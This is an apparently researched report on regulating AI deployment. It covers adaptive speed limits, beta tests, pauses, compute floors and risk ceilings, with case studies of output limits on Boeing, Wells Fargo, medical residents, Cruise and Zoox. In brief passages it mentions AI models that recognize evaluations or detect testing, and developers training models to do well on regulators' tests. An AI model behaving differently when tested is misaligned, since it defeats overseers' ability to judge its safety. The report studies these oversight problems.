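They prove that no other policy offers a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer knows and however little it cares about harm. A one-period example with invented numbers shows why. If the technology is good, full deployment is worth 10 to both society and the developer. If it is bad, society loses 30 but the developer loses only 10. Full deployment therefore benefits society on average if the technology has more than a 75% chance of being good, but it benefits the developer if that chance is above 50%.

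Suppose the regulator puts that chance at 80%. It allows full deployment and expects society to gain

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

If private evidence lowers the developer's estimate to 60%, the developer still deploys. This is bad for society, but no worse than what the regulator would have done without that evidence. If the evidence lowers the estimate to 40%, the developer holds back and spares society an expected loss of 14. Because the developer is less cautious than the regulator, society is always better off when the developer holds back. Private evidence can therefore raise the expected gain above 2 but never lower it. No policy can guarantee more than 2, since the developer might have no private evidence.

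The proof is harder with many periods, because a developer might go slowly just to wait for news. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that society still does at least as well as under the regulator's own plan.

This guarantee may be of little use if the regulator knows little. With an estimate of 70%, society would expect to lose 2, so the limit in the one-period example would be zero, even if the developer had excellent evidence that the technology was good. With more time, the regulator could allow a small trial and raise the limit if the trial went well.

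A speed limit also avoids some of the difficulty governments have in keeping their promises. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, an adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both provides this guarantee and is one the regulator would never want to rewrite later. A threat to revoke an indispensable company's license is less credible, because the government may not want to carry it out.

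Developers can scale back the deployment of some AI models, so the assumption that they can't is too pessimistic for those models. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, although it couldn't have switched off a stolen copy. A regulator can set a higher limit when it is confident that the developer could withdraw the model.

The bigger gap is that the developer doesn't choose how much effort to put into safety. In the main model, the technology is good or bad from the start, and the developer can't improve it. Koh and Sanguanmoo add a version in which a bad technology may become good over time, as safety research or new institutions reduce the harm. But the developer doesn't control how quickly this happens, so the theorem doesn't show that a speed limit makes developers more careful.

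A deployment limit might encourage developers to make their models safer if the regulator raised it only in response to evidence of safety. A limit that rises on fixed dates gives a developer the same increase whether or not it makes its model safer. When the increase depends on evidence, a developer that wants to expand has a reason to improve the evidence, either by making the model safer or by training it to do well on the regulator's tests.

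### Testing on a few users first

In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo compared an earlier version of their policy to a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a new product on a limited group of customers while the regulator watches. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted some form of sandbox for financial technology.

Guerreiro and colleagues work out how a similar arrangement for AI should operate. The regulator approves a model immediately if it expects little harm to the public. Otherwise, it sets a maximum number of users for a trial, which the paper calls a beta test. After seeing the results, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

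A bigger test is more likely to reveal a danger but exposes more people to it. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a test with μ users succeeds in producing information with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes success certain and α is less than 1. The best size, up to a maximum of κ, is

μ = κ × (αΛ*N*/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

*N* is the number of people who would use the model after a full release. Λ compares the expected gain per eventual user from making an informed decision with the expected net harm of letting one more person use the model now.

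Suppose a million people would eventually use the model, 10,000 testers would make success certain, and α is ½. If the regulator's Λ is 0.01, its best test has 2,500 testers and a 50% chance of success. The developer has a higher Λ because it ignores most of the harm to other people and is more optimistic about the risks. If the developer's Λ is 0.02, it wants 10,000 testers. The larger test would certainly produce information, but the regulator doesn't consider that certainty worth exposing another 7,500 people.

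Letting the regulator only accept or reject the finished product is not enough, because the developer would still choose the size of the test and make it too large. Banning the most dangerous models would not solve this, because developers would still test moderately risky ones on too many people.

Liability alone is also not enough. A developer that expects no harm won't worry about paying for it, and no company can pay for damage beyond its means. The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on expected harm, but it would have to tax optimistic developers more heavily to correct for their optimism, so they would pretend to be pessimistic. A direct limit on the size of the test works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

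If a model can recognize evaluations, a beta test has one advantage over a laboratory test, because the model is in real use. But a small trial is much better at finding common faults than rare disasters. If 2,500 people each use a model once without a serious failure, then by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.12%, which would mean 1,200 failures if a million people each used it once.

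The two-stage rule gives the best possible outcome in the 2025 paper, but that paper assumes the algorithm has already been built. In an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), the developer first chooses how ambitious a system to build. A more ambitious system is more useful, but its effects are less certain. The regulator could achieve the best outcome by promising to reject any system that doesn't have the ideal level of ambition.

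But the regulator wouldn't want to keep this promise. Once a developer has paid to build a riskier system, society does better if the regulator tests it and approves it when the results are good. The developer can predict this, so it may build something too risky. Testing and approval then limit the damage from a bad choice, but they don't stop the developer from making it.

Developers also choose their safety effort before the trial, and effort is harder to regulate than ambition. In the 2023 version, the regulator can see how ambitious a system is but not how much effort went into making it safe, so it couldn't enforce a rule against carelessness even if it always kept its promises. It can only reject systems whose faults show up in the trial, which gives developers a reason to fix those faults but much less reason to look for others.

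### Four ways to slow development

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) sets out four ways the US government could slow AI down. They limit development as well as deployment. The first two could require companies to use more of their computing power to serve customers, so that less is left for building new models.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on outside customers. Researchers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and companies might stockpile training data to use after the pause. The AI Futures Project sees a pause mainly as a stopgap while the government prepares something better.

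Another option is to require a company to devote minimum shares of its computing power, called compute floors, to two uses. For example, at least 70% could go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check the shares.

A safety floor would normally tempt companies to relabel ordinary research as safety research. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish the code and results of all research under the floor, with limited exceptions. A company that used the computing power set aside for safety to improve its products would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to their real models. The AI Futures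 Project therefore suggests starting with a floor of about 5% and raising it if the published research proves useful.

The government could also limit internal deployment by restricting which models a company uses for AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers might then get to use a new model before the company's own researchers could, which would reverse the present gap between internal and public models. The limit would also slow development most when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then much weaker than the newest one.

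The last option is a risk ceiling. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming period. The government would take a weighted average and require it to stay below a maximum, such as 1% per month. With three companies at that level for 18 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

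This is close to the 40% that the AI Futures Project thinks the policy might achieve, compared with 75% at full speed. But the total risk depends on how long the period lasts, and would be about 60% if the companies took 30 months at the same monthly risk. The AI Futures Project admits that even 1% is enormous, given that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

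It still considers a well-run risk ceiling the best of the four options. A company could meet the ceiling by choosing a less efficient but safer design, or by withdrawing a model that misbehaves. The other options reward neither choice. However, a ceiling depends much more on human judgment. Companies would press the assessors for lower risk estimates, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. A ceiling on near-term risk might also do little to encourage research that takes years to produce results.

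### A risk ceiling with a deadline

A strict ceiling on risk might slow American companies so much that a foreign competitor overtakes them. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both a maximum monthly risk and a maximum delay of 12 months.

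The model covers the same kind of takeoff period as Gan's model of races between firms. Computing power doubles every six months, and a developer divides it among customers, capability research and safety research. The monthly hazard of a catastrophe is

(*h* + *k* × speed) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger per month of having the current model in the world, *k* is the danger of each step to a more capable one, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of about 0.69 to *S* cuts the hazard in half. Gan then calculates how long it takes to make the final model safe enough:

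1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard is 2.82 per month. At that rate, a catastrophe within one month is about 94% likely.
2. The ceiling is 0.0492 per month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The final model's hazard is about 57 times as high, so it has to halve about 5.8 times.
3. If the developer spends all its computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. Reaching the ceiling therefore takes at least 17.2 months.
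4. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30.

The 17.2 months fit into the 30, but the developer also has to build the final model within those 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months isn't enough even if the developer devotes all its computing power to safety, so no rule could meet both promises.

Gan finds a strategy that works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so capability research takes only 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and the rest goes to safety.

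With safety research at that minimum productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose only 13% of the value they would have received over five years, but they get nothing for the first 30 months. Few companies could survive that long without revenue unless someone else funded them.

If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, the developer could serve customers again after 7.5 months. The loss over five years would be 4.1%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 8%. Better evidence about safety research would therefore greatly reduce the loss from keeping the same promises.

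All these figures rest on a scenario built from forecasters' judgments, not measurements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75% and the one-year lead as examples and said it was highly uncertain. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which was the AI Futures Project's guess about a different policy. The results change a lot with the inputs. If the final hazard were a tenth as high and the ceiling stayed the same, about 2.5 halvings would be enough, taking a little over seven months. If half of early safety knowledge became useless for later models, Gan's strategy would require safety research to be more productive than assumed.

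The arithmetic is more useful than the percentages because it shows what a regulator needs to find out before promising a ceiling and a deadline. It also illustrates Weitzman's trade-off. A risk ceiling fixes the level of risk and lets the delay vary, whereas compute floors fix the dates and let the risk vary. In Gan's simulation, the delay under a risk ceiling grows from 12 months to 25 if safety research is half as productive as expected.

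### Time that nobody uses for safety

Extra time can even make things worse if a developer does no safety work. Suppose a company has to go through three models. Each upgrade adds 5 points of hazard, and each month with a model adds 1 point. If the company spends one month on each model, the total is

3 × (5 + 1) = 18

If it slows down to four months per model and learns nothing about safety, the total is

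3 × (5 + 4) = 27

The company takes the same risky steps and is exposed to each model for longer. If it uses the extra time to halve every hazard, the total is 13.5 instead.

Gan gets similar results in the full scenario. If safety research achieves nothing, compute floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a lag on research models raises it by 16.8 points. The lag does worse because most of the time it adds comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

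A 12-month pause at the beginning is an exception, since it lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research achieves nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later gets through the dangerous stages faster. This assumes that hurrying doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it does, the pause could raise the risk.

If the developer resumes at its old pace after a pause, the hazard that a month of waiting removes is approximately

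*m* × *A* − *w*

*A* is the total hazard still ahead, *m* is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the hazard of keeping the current model for that month. At the start of Gan's scenario, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, so waiting a month reduces the hazard by a net 0.117 or so. If the company learns nothing about safety while it waits, *m* is zero and waiting only adds risk. In the scenario, a company that puts no computing power into safety research still learns at half its usual speed, for example by studying the models it has already deployed.

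An early pause is worthwhile even with little safety effort. Because the first model is not very dangerous, safety research that is only 2% as productive as Gan assumes would make up for a month of waiting. But the current model becomes more dangerous over time, and less hazard remains to be removed. After about 16 months, a pause increases the total hazard even if the company does its usual amount of safety research.

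Gan assumes that the developer obeys the rules and that computing power assigned to safety produces knowledge at a given rate. A real regulator might be able to check the computing power but not how well the researchers use it. Poor effort would have the same effect as unproductive research. Suppose safety research could be 80% as productive as Gan assumes, but the developer's carelessness means it gets only 60% of that benefit. The effective productivity is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, below the minimum of 0.57. The developer would need almost 36 months to reach the ceiling, even though its records would show every chip assigned to safety.

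Each rule requires the regulator to observe something different, and none of them requires it to observe effort directly:

| Rule | What the regulator must observe | What happens if the developer does no useful safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Tax or fixed cap on use | The amount of use | Harm falls only as far as use does |
| Adaptive speed limit | The scale of deployment and new evidence about its dangers | The limit stays low if the evidence is accurate |
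| Beta test and approval | The number of testers and the test results | The regulator can withdraw the model if the test reveals the fault |
| Pause | That no computing power goes to training or improving models | The same dangers return when the pause ends |
| Compute floors | How the company uses its computing power, and whether it publishes its safety research | Development continues more slowly, with longer exposure to each model |
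| Lag on research models | Which model the researchers use | Exposure grows most when models are most dangerous |
| Risk ceiling | The hazard itself, as assessors judge it | Development stops if the assessors are right |

Compute floors are relatively easy to check, but they give a developer little reason to do safety research well. The developer gets the same 5% of its computing power for capability research whether its published safety work is excellent or useless. Publishing useless work might embarrass the company, but probably not enough to matter in a close race.

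A risk ceiling gives a developer a much stronger incentive to do safety research, because reducing the hazard lets it move on to the next model sooner. This benefits the developer even if its customers don't care about safety. In Gan's scenario, each halving of the hazard takes 2.9 months of work with all the company's computing power. But the developer can skip one halving, and those 2.9 months of work, by persuading the assessors that the hazard is half its true level. The ceiling therefore rewards safety effort only to the extent that the assessors can tell a safer model from a more persuasive report.

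## What happened when regulators limited output in other industries?

Regulators have limited output in other industries where they couldn't see how carefully people worked. They have restricted how many planes Boeing could build, how large Wells Fargo could grow, how long doctors in training could work, and how many robotaxis could operate in San Francisco.

Researchers have run large experiments only on the medical limits. The limits on Boeing, Wells Fargo and the robotaxi company Cruise followed scandals or accidents and came with new managers, fines or extra inspections. These cases are better evidence of how a company gets a limit lifted than of how much safety the limit produced.

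### Boeing's monthly limit

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon, but nobody died. Oman Observer's *Boeing can increase 737 Max production* (2025) reports that the plane had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Workers had opened the panel to reach faulty rivets, and investigators found no record of its removal.

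The missing bolts were noticeable while the panel was exposed, but not after workers had covered it up. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needed to know how reliably thousands of workers followed procedures when nobody was checking, which was even harder to observe. Later that month, it limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 planes a month and increased its oversight of Boeing's factories.

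In May 2024, Boeing gave the FAA an improvement plan with six measures for tracking its progress. They included the share of workers who were proficient at their jobs, shortages of parts, hours spent redoing work, and jobs still unfinished when a plane left the assembly line. These measures track the conditions that lead to mistakes instead of counting accidents. For example, workers who go back to finish a job out of order may have to undo another team's completed work, as they did with the panel.

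The FAA has since raised the limit in steps:

| Date | Monthly limit | Planes per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 38 | 456 |
| October 2025 | 42 | 504 |
| May 2026 | 47 | 564 |

Yamat and Funk (2025) report that the FAA allowed the increase to 42 after its inspectors extensively reviewed Boeing's production lines. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reports that Boeing tested its production system at the higher rate before the final review for the increase to 47. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, has planned further increases of five planes each, about six months apart. This process works much like an adaptive speed limit, except that the company has to ask for each increase.

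Boeing had a strong reason to earn these increases. It had more than 6,200 planes on order, so every plane it was allowed to build already had a buyer, and an increase of five a month let it build 60 more a year. By comparison, the FAA sought only $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations that included the panel blowout, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. That is well under a tenth of the price of one 737 MAX.

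Ortberg also made a revealing comment about whether speed competes with care. Boeing had once hoped to build 57 planes a month at its factory in Renton, but he said it couldn't do so "with our current safety and quality processes". It is opening another production line in Everett instead. If he is right, faster production at Renton would have meant less care per plane, which is the condition under which a cap can raise safety effort. (He was speaking to investors, who wanted to hear that Boeing had changed.)

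However, the limit didn't restrict Boeing much for more than a year. Value the Markets reports that production in 2024 fell well below 38 a month because of investigations and an almost eight-week strike. Boeing reached the limit only in the second quarter of 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). In September 2026, the limit again mattered less than factory capacity. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX at 47* attributes the slow move to 47 a month to a lag in making wings.

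The limit may still have helped by keeping Boeing from rushing to catch up after the strike. But Boeing also replaced its senior leaders, faced more inspectors and had to win back its customers, any of which could have led to more careful work. Serious accidents are so rare that the accident record can't show whether the limit helped.

### Why Wells Fargo's limit lasted seven years

Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without its customers' permission. In *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the Federal Reserve blamed a strategy that put growth ahead of managing risk. The bank had no effective company-wide system for managing risk, so news of serious problems didn't properly reach its board.

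On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, which was $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank could keep taking deposits and making loans as long as the total stayed below that figure. The House Financial Services Committee's *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, lists what had to happen before the limit ended:

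1. The bank submits plans to improve its board's oversight and its risk management.
2. The Federal Reserve accepts the plans.
3. The bank adopts them and puts them into practice.
4. An independent reviewer examines the work, and the Federal Reserve is satisfied with the review.
5. The Federal Reserve confirms in writing that the bank has met the conditions.

JD Supra notes that the Federal Reserve also had to approve the reviewer. According to Wells Fargo (2018), this review would confirm that the bank had adopted the plans. A second review, after the limit ended, would judge whether the improvements worked and would last. The bank could therefore start growing again before the second review, although the Federal Reserve also made its own assessment.

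The bank expected to finish within the year and had asked for a deadline of September 30, 2018, for the independent review. It submitted plans in April 2018, and the Federal Reserve rejected them in May as too incomplete to evaluate. The bank submitted new plans in October, after two extensions. The Federal Reserve rejected those in March 2019, citing "illogical timeframes" and so many small errors that the plans were hard to believe.

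The committee's staff concluded that key leaders had focused on getting rid of the limit instead of fixing the bank. Emails the staff published support this. After the first rejection, one director asked whether the bank had "rushed the job in our zeal to clear this hurdle quickly". In June 2018 the chief executive, Tim Sloan, formally asked for more time to develop a "robust response". Two days earlier, he had told board members that he didn't think the bank needed an extension but that it should request one anyway, partly because doing so would make the new chief risk officer less likely to recommend fundamental changes.

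The report is partisan, and the full committee never adopted it. But the House Financial Services Committee's Republican staff also concluded, in a separate report, that the bank routinely submitted incomplete plans and missed deadlines between 2016 and 2019. They found the bank no closer to complying when Sloan left than when he took over.

His successor, Charlie Scharf, arrived in late 2019. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reports that he thought the limit might end within a year, because the law had kept the bank from telling him how things stood. He then learned that the Federal Reserve hadn't even accepted the plans. The bank was also under more than a dozen other public orders and had hundreds of private warnings to address. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reports that his team submitted a new plan in 2020 and the independent review in 2024. The review alone cost about $100 million.

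The limit ended on June 3, 2025, after the Federal Reserve reviewed the bank's work and made its own assessment (Federal Reserve, 2025). The rest of the order ended in March 2026, after the bank completed both outside reviews (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Weak incentives can't explain the delay, because the limit was expensive for Wells Fargo. *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018) reported that the bank expected to lose $300 million to $400 million in profit that year. By one measure that Advisor Perspectives cites, the total cost came to almost $39 billion, or more than $5 billion a year on average. The annual cost presumably rose because the bank missed growth that its rivals enjoyed. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* (2025) found that other large American banks' assets grew by between 18.5% and 141.8% during the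 freeze.

A company can therefore have billions of dollars to gain from improving and still take years to do it. Economic models of safety effort usually assume that a company knows how to be careful and only has to decide whether to. Wells Fargo's managers didn't understand how much was wrong, and some seem to have put their effort into satisfying the regulator. That effort failed because the Federal Reserve could tell a bad plan from a good one. If it had accepted the first plans, the limit might have ended in 2018 with most of the problems unfixed.

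The bank also adapted by selling its asset management business and student loans, shrinking its mortgage business, and expanding in trading and investment banking. As with Japan's limit on car exports, a company that couldn't grow tried to earn more at its existing size. The limit doesn't appear to have led the bank to seek those earnings from riskier assets, which would have been worrying. The average riskiness of its assets lagged behind.

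It is unclear how much the limit contributed to the repair. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor quoted in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025), credited focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision. Under the same supervision but without a limit, a bank might have improved as quickly, or it might have paid its fines and continued as before. The reviews also examined the bank's management, and better management doesn't guarantee that fewer customers were harmed.

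### Shorter shifts for doctors in training

After medical school, American doctors spend several years as residents, treating patients in hospitals while they train. Neither patients nor the hospital can tell how alert a resident is, but the hospital can count the hours the resident has worked. In 2003 the body that accredits residency programs limited residents to an average of 80 hours a week. In 2011 it also limited shifts for first-year residents, called interns, to 16 hours.

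Tired people perform worse in laboratories. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* cites an analysis of 60 studies in which residents' scores on many kinds of tests fell by 1.5 standard deviations after less than 30 hours awake. That would take an average performer down to about the 7th percentile. But a hospital has nurses, senior doctors and pharmacists who catch mistakes, so worse test scores needn't mean more deaths. Shorter shifts also mean doctors hand over patients more often, and information can get lost.

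Two large trials tested whether the 2011 rules helped patients. Both randomly assigned whole training programs either to keep those rules or to follow more flexible ones that let them choose shift lengths and the time off between shifts. The flexible programs still had to limit work to 80 hours a week.

The FIRST trial covered 117 surgical programs in 2014–2015 and about 139,000 patients. Bilimoria and colleagues reported in 2016 that 9.1% of patients in the flexible programs died or had a serious complication within 30 days, compared with 9.0% in the standard programs. The difference was not statistically significant. Residents in the flexible programs were about half as likely to say they had left in the middle of an operation because of the rules (7.0% compared with 13.2%).

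iCOMPARE studied internal medicine in 2015–2016. According to the trial's protocol, *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, it randomized 63 programs and compared how their patients' 30-day death rate changed from the previous year. Silber and colleagues published the results in 2019:

| | Year before the trial | Trial year |
|---|---|---|
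| Flexible rules | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| Standard rules | 12.7% | 12.2% |

The trial tested whether flexible scheduling rules raised the death rate by more than one percentage point, and found that they didn't. But the upper limit of its estimate was 0.93 points, so the flexible rules could still have caused as many as nine extra deaths per 1,000 patients. That would be a large effect for a scheduling rule, so the result doesn't show that the two sets of rules were equally safe.

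The trials also provide little evidence about the effects of working less overall, because both groups had the same weekly limit. The rules hardly changed how rested the interns were. In iCOMPARE, interns slept an average of 6.85 hours a day under the flexible rules and 7.03 under the standard ones, a difference of about 11 minutes. If a limit barely changes fatigue, it can't prevent many of the mistakes fatigue causes.

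Some smaller trials changed working hours more. In a 2004 trial by Landrigan and colleagues, intensive care interns worked shifts of either about 30 hours or 16 hours. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education* reports that the shorter shifts reduced the interns' working week by 15 to 20 hours. Serious errors were about 36% more common among interns on the long shifts, and serious diagnostic errors were 5.6 times as common.

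A similar trial by Landrigan and colleagues in six children's intensive care units, published in 2020, found the opposite. When the units stopped using shifts of 24 hours or more, residents made more serious errors, at 97 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79. This was probably because each resident was looking after more patients, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the shorter shifts were no longer associated with more errors. The hospitals had limited hours per doctor but still had the same number of patients, so some of the pressure moved to the number of patients per doctor, which nobody had limited.

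Observational studies are more favorable to shorter shifts, but some of the apparent benefit may have other causes. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients* combined 25 studies and found that shorter shifts were associated with 11% lower odds of death within 30 days. When the researchers left out studies that covered more than five years, the association disappeared outside surgery. Hospitals improve for many reasons over a long period, so comparing death rates before and after a rule may overstate the rule's effect. The two randomized trials in the analysis showed no significant effect. Shifts of 16 hours or less were associated with 16% lower odds of death, which leaves open the possibility that a stricter limit works better.

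In 2017 the accrediting body again let interns work up to 24 hours at a stretch, plus up to four hours to hand over their patients, but kept the 80-hour weekly limit. The earlier, shorter limit on shifts was the same however well a hospital supervised its residents, so it gave hospitals no reason to supervise them better. It could help only by making residents less tired.

### How Cruise lost its permits

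California lets robotaxis onto its roads in stages. A company first gets a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars with a human driver who can take over, then one to test without a driver, and then one to deploy. It also needs permits from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers and charge them. Regulators can't easily observe how the software behaves in rare situations.

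On August 10, 2023, the commission voted to let Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any time. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was on its way to an emergency. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The limit was to last until the DMV finished its investigation and Cruise took steps to make its cars safer.

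On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had misclassified the collision.

Halving the fleet roughly halved the chance that a Cruise car would be at the scene of the accident that night, but it didn't change how the car would behave there. All of Cruise's cars shared a fault, and in November the company recalled the software in 950 of them to correct it. The fleet limit had been in place for only six weeks, which is little time to fix faults, but nothing suggests that having fewer cars on the road helped Cruise find this one before the accident.

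The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The main reasons it gave were that the cars were not safe enough for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the collision video Cruise showed DMV officials ended when the car first stopped. The officials learned of the dragging that followed from another government agency and got the full video only after asking for it.

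Cruise said it had shown regulators the full video. A law firm it hired reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the video in meetings with regulators, sometimes over a bad internet connection, and had relied on it without mentioning that the car had dragged a pedestrian. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found no evidence of a deliberate plan to deceive them. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

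Cruise stopped all its driverless operations in the United States within days of the suspension. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension may have ended Cruise, but the business was also losing billions of dollars, and General Motors cited the cost and growing competition as reasons for leaving.

California could carry out its threat because little depended on Cruise. San Franciscans could still take a taxi or a robotaxi from its rival Waymo. The episode also shows a weakness in permits that depend on a company's honesty, which is that a larger penalty for an accident gives the company more to gain by playing it down. California made honesty a condition of the permit, so a company could also lose its business for concealing an accident.

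### The federal ceiling on unusual cars

Federal law limits how many robotaxis can be exempted from national car safety standards. Those standards assume a human driver, so they require things like brake pedals and mirrors. A company that wants to sell cars without them can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for an exemption, but each exemption can generally cover no more than 2,500 vehicles a year.

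In July 2026, NHTSA gave its first exemption for commercial robotaxis to Zoox, which Amazon owns. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that Zoox can deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those for windshield wipers, rear visibility and brakes, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Zoox still needs permission from each state where it wants to operate.

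The ceiling depends on how a car is built, not how well it drives. Waymo's cars have had steering wheels and pedals and meet the ordinary standards, so Waymo could put any number on the road without an exemption. A Zoox car that drove better would still count toward the 2,500. The ceiling therefore gives Zoox no reason to improve its software, but another condition of the exemption might, because NHTSA can issue "operational authorizations" and may expand them as Zoox's technology matures.

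That condition could reward either good driving or being first. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) highlights the promise that safety rules will evolve "as Zoox's technology advances". A rule that changes to suit one company's technology may not suit its competitors. Whether the condition rewards good driving depends largely on what evidence NHTSA demands before it expands an authorization. In June the agency withdrew a proposed program for evaluating driverless cars, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), though that program would have been voluntary. NHTSA is now funding a three-year project to gather data for the first national performance standards.

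The ceiling itself may not last. On July 22, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress to "lift restrictive deployment caps" while requiring companies to have safety management systems. Two weeks earlier, NHTSA had warned developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars obstructing police and other emergency workers. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. Three years before, a collision with a fire engine had led California to halve Cruise's fleet. Now the federal government was moving toward higher limits while a similar problem continued. A ceiling fixed by statute doesn't fall when cars obstruct emergency workers, so NHTSA would have to use its other powers.

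### Who showed that the problem was fixed?

The limits differed most in what a company could do to get them lifted:

| Limit | What would lift it | Who produced the evidence | Reason to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 38 planes a month | FAA approval for each increase | Boeing's quality data and FAA inspectors in its factories | Thousands of planes already ordered |
| Wells Fargo, $1.95 trillion in assets | Approved plans, carried out and reviewed | The bank, a reviewer the Federal Reserve approved, and the Federal Reserve | Billions of dollars in lost profit |
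| Residents, 16-hour shifts for interns | A new rule for every program | Independent researchers | None from the limit itself |
| Cruise, half its fleet | End of the investigation and corrective action | Mostly Cruise, which had the cars' data and video | Room to grow in San Francisco |
| Zoox, 2,500 cars a year | An act of Congress | None required for the ceiling | None from the ceiling, some from its operational authorizations |

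The limits on Boeing, Wells Fargo and Cruise depended on evidence that each company had fixed its problems, so each had a reason to produce that evidence. The medical limit and the federal ceiling treated careful and careless organizations alike. Boeing and Wells Fargo eventually satisfied their regulators, but Cruise did not.

The FAA and the Federal Reserve could check for themselves, which probably mattered. The FAA had inspectors in Boeing's factories. Federal Reserve staff met Wells Fargo's managers every week in 2018 and spoke privately with directors and executives, so they knew a lot about the bank before it submitted any plan. The DMV had to rely on Cruise's account of what its car had done until another agency contradicted it.

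The money the companies stood to gain led them to invest in new managers, training and controls, but it also gave them a strong incentive to impress the regulator. Sloan's request for an extension and Cruise's silence about the dragging were both attempts to influence how the regulator saw them. As with a risk ceiling, the incentive improves safety only if the regulator is hard to fool, and the three companies were much easier to inspect than an AI model that can detect when it is being tested.

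These cases are also a biased sample because they are famous. Regulators have probably imposed and lifted small limits on many other companies without much news coverage, and those companies' experience might be better or worse.

### Where AI differs

AI changes much faster than aircraft or banks. Boeing waited 21 months for its first production increase, and Wells Fargo's limit lasted 88 months. The 737 MAX barely changed during Boeing's wait, so evidence about how Boeing built it in 2024 was still relevant in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and replaced it with Fable 5.1 in September. By the time a review as long as either of these ended, few people would still be using the model under review. A regulator could instead review how the developer works, as the Federal Reserve did, but then a good result would be weaker evidence about any particular model.

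The worst harms from AI are also rarer, which leaves regulators with less evidence. Boeing builds hundreds of similar planes a year, and the FAA gets new figures on rework and unfinished jobs from each one. Robotaxis drive enough miles to have an accident record. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to go about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. That figure again comes from the rule of three, applied to the human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

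If Zoox put 2,500 cars on the road at the start of each year and each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 125 million miles in the first year and 250 million in the second, or 375 million in total. The federal ceiling would therefore let one company gather this evidence within its two-year exemption, provided its software doesn't change so much that the early miles stop counting. An AI developer that releases a few models a year has no comparable way to show that a catastrophe is unlikely.

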